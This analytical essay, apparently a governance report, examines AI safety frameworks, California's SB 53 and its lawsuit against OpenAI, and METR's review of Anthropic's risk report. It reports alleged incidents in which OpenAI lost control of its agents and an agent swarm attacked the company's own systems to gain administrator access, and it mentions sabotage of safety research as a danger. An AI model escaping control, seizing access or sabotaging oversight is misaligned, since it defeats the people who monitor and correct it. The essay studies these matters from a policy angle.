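The California Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted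 to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims.

This is very close to the conduct that SB 53 addresses, a gap between what a developer wrote and what it did. But the laws listed on the front page of the complaint are older and more general, covering unfair competition and public nuisance. Under them, the state can seek a court order to make OpenAI change how it works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide. A company that has just finished an enormous training run may find such an order more alarming than a $1 million fine.

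The choice of laws also shows that companies' safety documents already had legal consequences. A business that misleads its customers can break consumer law even if no other statute requires it to publish a framework. SB 53 adds that requirement and makes a broken commitment punishable even when nobody was deceived.

### Two frameworks at one company

In December 2025, Anthropic prepared for SB 53 by publishing a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes in terms close to the statute's how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026.

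The Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could follow its usual policy fully and still have no plan for an accident that kills 200 people, which the law expects it to have considered. Rewriting one document to cover both definitions would probably make it less useful for its original purpose.

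Anthropic's two frameworks define catastrophic risk differently and have separate version numbers, and Anthropic can revise one without changing the other. They lack the shared border that the museum's two maps of California had. A campaigner who quotes the Responsible Scaling Policy and an official who quotes the compliance framework may be talking about different commitments without realising it.

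Here the developer also does the tailoring, whereas in the kind Star thought essential, the regulator would turn a shared text into its own checklist. A regulator that did this could go back to the original and look for anything it missed. Instead, the official receives a document in which the developer has already made the difficult choices. The official can still read the other policy, since both are public, but has to work out whether the promises in it count.

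The statute doesn't settle that question. It defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to qualify. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework, that it has published one, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. If this argument succeeds, a company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them carries no direct penalty, and include only promises it can easily keep in the compliance document.

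The ban on misleading statements limits this strategy. It covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview. If Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that a safeguard was in place when it knew it wasn't, the Attorney General could act without deciding which document was the legal framework. Acting on a sincere promise that the company later abandoned would be much harder.

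SB 53 requires a developer to publish each materially modified framework and justify the change, but not to keep the previous text online, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework. The state could presumably subpoena an old version. A watchdog can't, yet it needs the old version to compare what a company did in March with what its framework promised at the time, which is the most basic task in enforcement. Zhu found that companies' own accounts leave out many material changes, so a changelog is a poor substitute.

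### Whose standards?

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it called for a stronger version. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This rule would apply to every covered developer, whatever it had promised in its framework, so it would close part of the gap that the attack exposed.

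It would leave another part open. The state's complaint describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked the company's own systems and obtained administrator access. No third party was involved, so that attack would seem to fall outside the conduct OpenAI described. Sabotage of OpenAI's safety research, one of the dangers behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, would seem to fall outside it too.

One expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for its competitors, and might help the company show regulators and investors that it cared about safety. The rule could still be a good one even if both are true. But the possible effect on competitors is a reason to look closely at who would pay for the monitoring. SB 53 already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties.

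State recommendations published in November 2026 propose that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. A developer could then no longer lower its legal risk by promising less, because the state's minimum would apply whatever the developer wrote. Developers with the same kind of model would also have roughly the same obligations to the public, which isn't true today.

The usual objection to fixed standards is that they go out of date or prove unworkable, as Anthropic found with its DNA screening test and its safety buffer. California's legislators expected the same problem even with SB 53's definitions, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year. Anthropic praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

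A state minimum might also lead companies that now do more than it would require to cut back to the standard and describe themselves as fully compliant. The present law creates a similar risk, because a company that writes down an unusually strict commitment exposes itself to penalties that rivals with vaguer commitments avoid.

Another problem is that several states are setting standards at once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom hoped the law would be a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois now have counterparts. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A company can manage two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one.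 If each state also set its own thresholds and tests, companies might write a separate compliance framework for each, which would split the shared document further. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one.

These objections are strongest against a state that wants to dictate which tests to run or what score is dangerous, and much weaker against rules about how companies write and keep their promises. Grinnell let his collectors think what they liked about evolution but was strict about labels. California could similarly require a developer to state every condition on a safeguard in the same place as the safeguard, to publish any new interpretation before relying on it, and to keep old versions online. None of these rules depends on the science of testing,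 and the rule about interpretations would have forced OpenAI to explain its cybersecurity clause before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, when the explanation could still have been challenged.

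## Anthropic's risk report and its outside reviewer

A developer can follow its safety framework fully and still misjudge how dangerous its models are. Anthropic estimates the danger of its own models in *risk reports*, which it publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August 2026 edition covers both the models Anthropic sells and those only its staff can use, including Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5.

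In a system card, Anthropic mostly lists test results and comments on them. In a risk report, it argues for a conclusion. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests on eight numbered claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. A critic who distrusts the tests can set that claim aside and ask whether the other three are enough. (Anthropic also printed a review of the argument by Claude, which is hardly an independent reviewer.)

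A risk report looks back over several months, so it can include failures that nobody knew about when a model was released. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after the report was published, highlights a gap in the company's chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### Safety cases

This kind of document resembles the *safety case* used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each depends on something an inspector can examine, such as a stress calculation or a maintenance record. Ideally, engineers start writing it while they can still change the design, and keep revising it for as long as the system operates. An independent reviewer then examines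 it, and a nuclear regulator can refuse to let the operator start the reactor.

Critics complained in 2026 that AI developers had borrowed the term and dropped much of the practice. Anthropic's risk reports deserve some of this criticism. They do have numbered claims, a list of limitations and regular updates, and outsiders review parts of them. But Anthropic decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and no reviewer can stop a release.

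*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic formalised its argument about misalignment more than its argument about automated research, the topic that led to a disagreement with METR.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic uses its models to build better models. If this makes progress much faster, the company has less time to find the problems in one model before it starts relying on the next.

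Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the lack of any public sign of automation supported it.

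METR could judge Anthropic's argument bad but its conclusion right only because Anthropic had written out its reasoning. A list of test scores would have given METR much less to disagree with.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

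METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

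The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. It left out the doubt, though, and the doubt mattered because two is where the company had put its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version of that threshold in two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
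- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In an estimate this rough, a 1.5% difference is almost no evidence about the risk, but it can determine which rules apply, including whether a risk report must have outside review.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time" and said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

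### Eleven weeks with internal data

On the same day, METR published a broader study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's records on training, staffing and unreleased models. They did not ask for or receive a chance to try those models.

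Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

The main evidence they could publish was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after that. The later line was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

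That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors.

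METR dated each unreleased model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

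METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

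Judging by these figures, Anthropic and METR may partly have been answering different questions. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. The threshold is measured against its pace in an earlier period. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI is multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Progress could therefore have reached the threshold while AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

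### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on missing evidence, and it listed what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of progress in training methods, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

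Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up, as Brinsa reports, citing the Associated Press.

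This argument is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving dangerously fast, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

Anthropic had used this kind of argument before. Earlier in 2026, it attributed the gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling these interviews its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

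### What a reader can still check

The redactions left METR's chart of benchmark scores visible, and within days dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had redrawn it several ways, using one of Anthropic's models to make the graphs. One version shows only public models, and another follows only the largest model family of the time. dprkay, who had no inside access to Anthropic, thought the scores fitted a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at about 1.63 times the earlier slope. That is a smaller acceleration than METR's main estimate but well within its range.

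Readers can also test the published numbers against each other. In informal polls on Slack, where employees voted with emoji, they reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it looks absurd next to a doubling of overall progress. Cotra argues that the two numbers could fit together:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each used to contribute half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
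2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). To find methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power, Anthropic would need four to nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

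Cotra had to assume how much each input matters, and other weights would give quite different answers, so the match with the polls is less impressive than it looks. The calculation does show that a twelvefold speed-up in individual work is consistent with a doubling of the company's pace.

Tests of public models offer another check, which other researchers can repeat. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's tests of such models. These tests cannot cover the unreleased models that contributed most to the change in the November assessment.

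Nobody outside can check the 80% figure or METR's finding about bottlenecks, because the reasons behind both are redacted. Readers can only decide how far to trust METR on these points.

### The same threshold for investors

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must give investors before such a sale. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), an amendment about a week later added the third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. By then, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

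In a further amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy permits this because either observation or expectation is enough. Anthropic could say that it expected to be moving twice as fast, accept that the threshold applied, and leave open whether it was already doing so. It neither accepted nor rejected Cotra's view, which was that METR's evidence and the wording of the policy together put Anthropic over the line already. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.)

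Expectations are worth including because a warning based on observation alone could arrive long after the company needs it. METR needed about a year of scores to see the change of pace. Anthropic had similarly applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 before it knew whether the model required them.

But Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its expectations, the grounds that outsiders are least able to examine. Outsiders can partly check the company's observed progress against METR's chart, but its expectations depend on forecasts for future models, and METR's account of those forecasts was redacted.

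In August, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, so if it expected the pace to rise even slightly, it expected to cross the threshold. Whether it should have said so under this wording depends on how far ahead "expect" applies. A company that can set that period itself can control when it has to make an announcement.

Investors will read the announcement differently from safety researchers, who see the threshold as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Shareholders could therefore also take crossing the threshold as a sign that the plan is working.

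Investors have some protections that readers of a risk report lack. They can sue over a materially false claim in a registration statement. They can also compare every version of the statement, because the Securities and Exchange Commission keeps them all online, including Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from 17 November. But the Commission doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and it has no particular expertise in how fast AI research is moving.

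### Who can act on a disagreement

METR reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation and on Anthropic's terms. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided access too. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. More generally, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

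The terms have varied between reviews. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR everything it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether redactions were appropriate for the February report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report.

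| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | The full report, including redacted passages | Some of the report |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some private material | Much of the evidence behind the report |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Nothing from METR's review, although Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private report, internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

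Anthropic had little reason to censor the October review, since METR had seen few secrets. In November, METR could reach a much better-informed judgement but could show readers less of the basis for it. Deeper access may often involve this trade-off, which is probably worth making as long as readers trust the reviewer and the reviewer says what has been left out.

Anthropic also controlled what the assessment covered. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check would have interested almost everyone who reads these documents, because how a company uses its computing power is some evidence of how seriously it takes its own warnings.

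Outside review still improved the public record. METR found the miscounted survey answer, revealed that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant "just below two, and possibly above", and gave a range where Anthropic had said only which side of a threshold the figure fell on. Without the review, readers would have learned these things only if Anthropic had chosen to disclose them.

METR could not make Anthropic do anything about them. Under the company's policy, McCandlish decides what the threshold means in disputed cases. As a co-founder, McCandlish also belongs to the group of seven that will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale, enough to outvote outside investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses most of the board and could press the company through those directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together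 to overrule the trust.

Governments have more power to intervene. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. California's law doesn't require outside review, so another developer could make the same claim about its research without giving any outsider access.

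A forum with such powers would also need to move quickly. METR's review appeared twelve weeks after the August report. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in twenty-four.

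## Cooperation, deliberate vagueness or ceremony: three explanations compared

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report disagreed with it about the pace of research but accepted its main conclusion. This could be a success for flexible documents. It could also be that Anthropic worded the report to suit itself, or that neither the report nor the review changed anything Anthropic did. Each of these explanations draws on an older theory.

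### The argument for flexible documents

The case for leaving safety documents loose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The groups that use the documents disagree about what safety means.
2. They have to work together before they can settle that disagreement.
3. A text that each group can use in its own way makes this possible.
4. Some looseness is therefore worth keeping.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts that treat safety differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated it as protection from the harm a system does in ordinary use, including discrimination. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, was mainly about preventing disasters with mass casualties or enormous financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang concludes that "AI safety" is itself a boundary object, because it gives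 different communities a loose common understanding without a precise definition.

Researchers have not reached a consensus either on what makes a research topic count as AI safety, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). A University of Nottingham blog post distinguishes the AI safety that politicians talk about from the detailed technical work of the same name, which the post's author found "quite alien".

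Wang's examples support the premise better than the label "boundary object". Under Star's stricter definition, the groups would also have to need the phrase for joint work and make it more exact. The best candidate is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Wang describes as covering everything from civil rights to biosecurity. An agency could write detailed rules from the part that concerned it, but Wang doesn't examine whether any did.

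The premise of cooperation is strongest where each side knows things the other doesn't. Governments know little about unreleased models unless developers tell them. Developers also lack knowledge, since the expertise needed to reduce harm "often lies outside the companies", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*. But some groups don't need to cooperate. A state can sue a company without sharing any of its aims, and a campaigner may want to stop a product rather than help improve it.

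The claim that a flexible text makes cooperation possible is the weakest of the three explanations, because these groups also cooperate in other ways. The US government's AI testing centre has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of AI laws. People also carry knowledge between groups. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, maps how researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies.

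Even where a document helps, its looseness may not be the reason. Grinnell's collectors cooperated by following strict rules about labels. In the discussion below *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a commenter suggests using safety cases to connect technical approaches that have developed mostly in isolation. A safety case is much more tightly structured than a model card. The clearest success among the cards, which involved a dispute over unknown ages in a set of photographs, also depended on two teams being able to talk to each other.

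The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. It gives a good reason to leave the purpose of a test unspecified when readers have different purposes, but much less reason to leave unspecified what a developer must do after a model fails the test.

A loose term can also hide a disagreement that people ought to discuss. In Wang's example, people who fear China and people who fear human extinction can both support American export controls on advanced chips as a safety measure. Yet the resulting tension with China might increase the danger of a catastrophe as much as the controls reduce it, and Wang thinks people overlook this trade-off when both groups call their aim safety.

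### Vagueness as a strategy

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg challenged the belief that people in organisations should always try to be clear. They often have several conflicting goals, and a vague statement may serve those goals better than an exact one. Eisenberg called this *strategic ambiguity* and argued that it does three things:

- It promotes "unified diversity", which means that people with different views can support the same words.
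- It makes it easier for an organisation to change.
- It strengthens what an audience already believes about the speaker, and it protects people in privileged positions.

Eisenberg's idea of unified diversity is almost the same as that of a boundary object, so he wasn't simply accusing managers of evasion. In *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, a review of the collected essays, Evans says Eisenberg's work treats ambiguity as a force for individual and social transformation.

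The rival explanation for safety documents is that their vagueness is deliberate. A developer that promises "adequate" safeguards can decide later what counts as adequate without breaking its word, so the promise barely constrains it. The promise also changes few minds, because customers who already trust the developer will read more into the word than campaigners who don't.

Organisation researchers disagree about whether ambiguity prevents collective action or helps it (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010). An ambiguous safety framework can easily both help the company that wrote it and hinder the official who has to apply it.

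It is hard to show that a company was vague on purpose. OpenAI's cybersecurity clause allowed a convenient reading when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI had written it ten months earlier and may just have drafted it badly. A company may also be vague because it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic had good reason to drop its sixfold safety buffer, since nobody could calculate one reliably.

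### Documents as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations keep adding formal policies because the policies bring legitimacy, even though researchers often find that daily work doesn't follow them. An organisation with the expected departments and procedures looks responsible, which helps it to attract money and defend itself, whether or not the procedures work. For example, a No Smoking sign protects an employer from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Managers whose plans fail can cite an economic analysis as proof that they acted prudently, even if nobody read it.

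Following every expected procedure would get in the way of the work, and close inspection would reveal that staff weren't doing so. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff do whatever the job requires. Organisations also choose goals that are hard to measure, so hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes rare or a formality. Outsiders often accept this because a government agency finds it easier to rely on an organisation's credentials than to check its results.

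Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where people can't easily judge the product. A customer or a court can examine a car and find it defective, but a school's graduates are much harder to judge. Judging an AI model's safety is more like judging the graduates, at least until something goes wrong.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, similarly argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work, but seldom check the work itself. This describes Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures fairly well.

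Critics of SB 53 have similar worries. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) scores the law against four principles from a longer list and gives it an average of 1.75 out of 5. On governance, it objects that the law requires large developers only to describe what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

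A ceremony can be honest. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who publicly support a policy also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that this may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Anthropic expresses a similar hope when it calls its own policy a "forcing function".

### What each explanation predicts

| | Cooperation | Deliberate vagueness | Ceremony |
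|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Every group that needs the document for its work | Mainly the author, who keeps its options open | The author, who looks responsible, and officials who can show that they demanded something |
| What happens in a dispute | The groups work out a more exact version together | The author chooses the reading that suits it | The author points to its procedures, and nobody checks the work |
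| Which changes the author announces | Those that affect other groups' work | Strengthenings clearly, weakenings vaguely | New committees, sections and procedures, whatever happens in practice |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits deliberate vagueness best. OpenAI and the Midas Project did not agree on a shared reading, and OpenAI adopted the reading that required least of it. The pattern of announcements is less helpful because the difference Zhu found between weakenings and strengthenings is too small and uneven to decide between the explanations.

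OpenAI's decision to interrupt its own training in August is hard to explain as ceremony, because a framework kept only for show would not have disrupted its work. The Hugging Face break-in also gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but the restrictions on Astra still followed closely from the test results and the threshold.

Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" fits poorly with the theory of deliberate vagueness, because METR's alternative, "roughly two", would have been vaguer and closer to the company's private view. Meyer and Rowan's theory fits better, because it predicts that organisations will make elaborate displays of confidence. The wording also kept the company below its own threshold, so a definite statement can sometimes protect a company's freedom better than a vague one.

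### When the law adopts what companies wrote

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination in very general terms. Her theory of *legal endogeneity* describes how the companies subject to a law can end up supplying its meaning:

1. A legislature passes a law with open-ended terms.
2. Employers, advised by lawyers and personnel managers, set up visible structures such as grievance procedures to signal that they comply.
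3. The structures become so common that people take them for compliance itself.
4. Judges defer to them, often without asking whether they work.

*Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) explains Edelman's theory that such structures tend to embody the values of managers and businesses rather than the goals of the regulation.

SB 53 looks like an example, because its ten topics resemble the contents of frameworks that companies had already published. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. One of the nine was Anthropic's own proposal, written as a recommendation for legislators. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of influence in 1977, using the example of carmakers trying to shape the legal standard for an adequate car.

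But Edelman's employers were filling in a law that already existed, whereas AI developers wrote their frameworks before there was a law, with help from METR and the British government. So far, California shows that an industry can influence what legislators write, but it doesn't show judges accepting a framework as proof of compliance.

Legislators have also added duties that companies did not choose. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, traces part of the support for SB 53's whistleblower protections to a May 2024 scandal over OpenAI pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it. SB 53 also requires incident reports and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, calls for a public computing cluster. CSIS found security requirements in every text it compared except Anthropic's proposal.

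The history of compulsory outside evaluation gives some support to both sides. Legislators added the requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's first draft also contained it, but legislators dropped it after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Illinois has since enacted it. Two of the three states therefore dropped the requirement that would have let outsiders check the work, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

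CSIS describes the process as a "coevolution" between governments and companies. *Beyond Endogeneity* similarly argues that firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended rules together. This seems right for the EU. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the companies that signed the Code, but it also told OpenAI and Anthropic that their voluntary documents were insufficient.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test Edelman's theory. The case would be an example of legal endogeneity if OpenAI argued that it took reasonable care because it had a safety framework like those of other leading developers, and the judge agreed without asking whether the framework had worked. At the moment, though, the state is using OpenAI's internal policies as evidence against the company.

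### Who writes the document, and what readers can know

The three explanations mostly leave out why one group gets to write the document that all the others must use. Huvila (2011) addresses this question in *The politics of boundary objects*, arguing that people use archaeological reports, which communities with conflicting interests share, to gain authority over other groups as well as to connect with them. A passage quoted in *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* makes the stronger claim that creating or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention", meaning an attempt to make one group's view of the subject the accepted one.

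Safety frameworks give the labs that write them this kind of power. When OpenAI chose three kinds of dangerous capability to track, it also influenced what others would argue about. Critics can dispute whether a model has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but they can less easily use the framework to object to discrimination or lost jobs, because it has no thresholds for either. Critics of surveillance had the same problem with model cards that reported only accuracy.

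If Huvila is right that this *always* happens, it can't help us choose between the explanations, because even a fully cooperative document would be an exercise of power. But the amount of power varies. Archaeologists write the reports that land developers use, whereas AI developers write most of their own safety documents, although the EU's form now sets the headings for the basic facts about a model.

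The same guide reports that Geoffrey Bowker and Star limited the concept to groups that are relatively equal. They would not call the weights and measures that rulers imposed on a colony boundary objects, even if everyone there used them. A leading AI company and the European Commission are perhaps equal enough, since the company has the information and the Commission can keep the company's models off the market. The company and the people affected by its models are not relatively equal.

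*Awkwardness of becoming a boundary object* (2016), an interview study of 16 Swedish archaeology professionals, adds the practical condition that a report works as a boundary object only if it makes what it discloses accessible to related communities. METR's November assessment only partly meets this standard, because readers received its conclusions about bottlenecks without the evidence.

Full disclosure would not solve everything. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it, and they list ten limits of transparency. For instance, engineers with complete access to an image recognition system could not say exactly why it mislabelled people. An organisation can also publish so much that readers miss the important part, and disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on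 it. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying how people, institutions and software work together, instead of only looking inside the software.

Better wording would not be enough. If a developer published a system card with a number for every threshold and the full results of every test, readers would learn far more than they do now, but they still wouldn't know how the model would behave inside a particular company. That also depends on who uses it there, what it can access and who is monitoring it.

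Readers also need the time and skill to question what they see. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make this point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". For example, METR needed eleven weeks to critically review a single threshold.

### Telling the explanations apart

One useful test, which requires no inside information, is to ask who would be worse off if an imprecise sentence were made exact. Cooperation may explain the imprecision if engineers, customers and officials need different things from the sentence, but not if only its author would lose anything. OpenAI's cybersecurity clause left unclear whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and no reader needed that ambiguity. By contrast, a precise definition of "significantly help" might tie every company to a test that soon stops working.

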